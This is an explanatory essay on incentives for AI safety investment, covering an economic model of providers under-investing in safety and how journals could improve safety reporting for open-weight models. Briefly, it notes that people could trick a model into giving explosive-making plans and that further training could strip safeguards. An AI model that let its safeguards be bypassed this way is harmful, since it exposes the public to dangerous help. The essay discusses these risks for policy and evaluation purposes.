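Even when customers care about safety, a developer that supplies a language model to other firms may spend too little on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows why by modelling a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the language model gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers but the provider's doesn't.

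The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm can add safety training of its own before the firms compete for customers. A safer model saves the firms money, so they will pay the provider more for it. But bargaining splits that saving between the two sides. Because the provider pays the full cost of its safety training and receives only part of the benefit, it does too little of it.

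Let *n* be the provider's safety data, counting the untreated model as 1, and let *k* be the data that one firm adds. Tsoy assumes that the firm then has an effective total of

*k* + *n*^ρ

where ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data is less relevant to the firm's own task. Suppose that data costs the same for everyone, that firms pay a flat subscription and that they still add some data themselves. If there are *m* firms and the provider keeps a share φ of the gain, it chooses

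*n* = (*m*ρφ)^(1/(1−ρ))

or 1 if the formula gives less than that. The cheapest arrangement for everyone together is the same formula with φ equal to 1.

In an invented example, ten firms each want an effective total of 6, a unit of data costs 1, and ρ is a half.

| Provider's share of the gain | Data the provider adds | Data each firm adds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 1 | 34 |
| 50% | 5.25 | 3.5 | 40.25 |
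| None | 0 | 5 | 50 |

In this example, every firm reaches the same level of safety in all three rows, but when the provider does less, the firms repeat the same work ten times over and the total cost rises by almost half. In other versions of Tsoy's model, the firms add nothing themselves, so the provider's decision sets the level of safety, which may be too low.

Tsoy assumes that firms pay for access and mentions open-weight models only as a possible extension. The last row still roughly applies to these models, because a developer that gives its model away has no fee to raise. Some developers gain in other ways, such as by selling a hosted version or attracting customers to their other products. OpenAI had a reputation and a large business to protect when it released gpt-oss, which may partly explain why it paid for tests that few other developers ran.

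The firms in the example make up for what the provider leaves out because they suffer when something goes wrong. A travel agency loses customers if its chatbot misbehaves. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to add safeguards, and the travel agency's safeguards don't affect that person's copy. Tsoy also considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks. The case for relying on downstream firms is therefore weakest for the harms that tampering tests and data filtering address.

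Tsoy considers several remedies. A legal minimum for the provider's safety work would raise safety, but a very strict one could make the provider leave the market. A subsidy avoids that problem and could pay for work that benefits all the firms, although somebody has to fund it. A subsidy seems to suit a free model better, since the provider may have no profits to lose to a fine. Public money and shared effort have already produced some of the best evidence on lasting safeguards, including *Deep Ignorance*, which came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

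### What a journal can add

Journals offer credit that doesn't depend on sales. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first appeared as a preprint in January 2025. It claimed to be the "first open research" to show that a language model could learn to reason purely through reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by receiving rewards for good answers. The word "open" allowed for the possibility that OpenAI, which already had reasoning models, had done the same in private. The preprint had a short passage on training the model to be harmless, but its table of contents listed no section on safety.

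*Nature* published a revised version of the paper in September 2025, in which Guo and colleagues include a statement on ethics and safety. They warn that people could trick the model into giving dangerous answers, such as plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning could make those plans more workable. They acknowledge that further training could weaken its protections. In a supplement, they report results from public and in-house safety tests, including tests in several languages and attempts to bypass the safeguards.

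Guo and colleagues rated the model's own safety as moderate, about equal to that of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher when the model ran with a "risk control system". The moderate rating is the relevant one for people who download the weights, because they can run the model without that system. The statement lists tampering as a risk but doesn't include a tampering test among the evaluations.

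The revised paper is more useful to someone deciding whether to use the model. Comparing the two texts doesn't show how much *Nature*'s referees influenced the additions, because the team may have had other reasons for making them. Referees could ask for a better account of the model, but they could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. DeepSeek had published the weights in January, eight months before the paper appeared in the journal.

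Referees also need to know what to ask for, since a request for "safety tests" can produce very different answers. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked reports on three closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against 23 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, yet all three missed the same seven criteria. For example, none gave full details of how the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities.

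Such details can change the conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology lab work. It used an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version hid a real increase in ability. A referee who followed the checklist would have asked which version OpenAI used.

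For open-weight models, a journal or conference could add a few questions to such a list: how much training data the developers removed, whether they tested a modified copy, and what result would have stopped the release. These questions would help most if reviewers asked them before the tests, as in a Registered Report, because the developers could still act on the answers. But a company that already has millions of users can publish its weights without waiting for referees. Journals have more influence over university groups and volunteer projects, which need the publication more and are less able to afford the tests.
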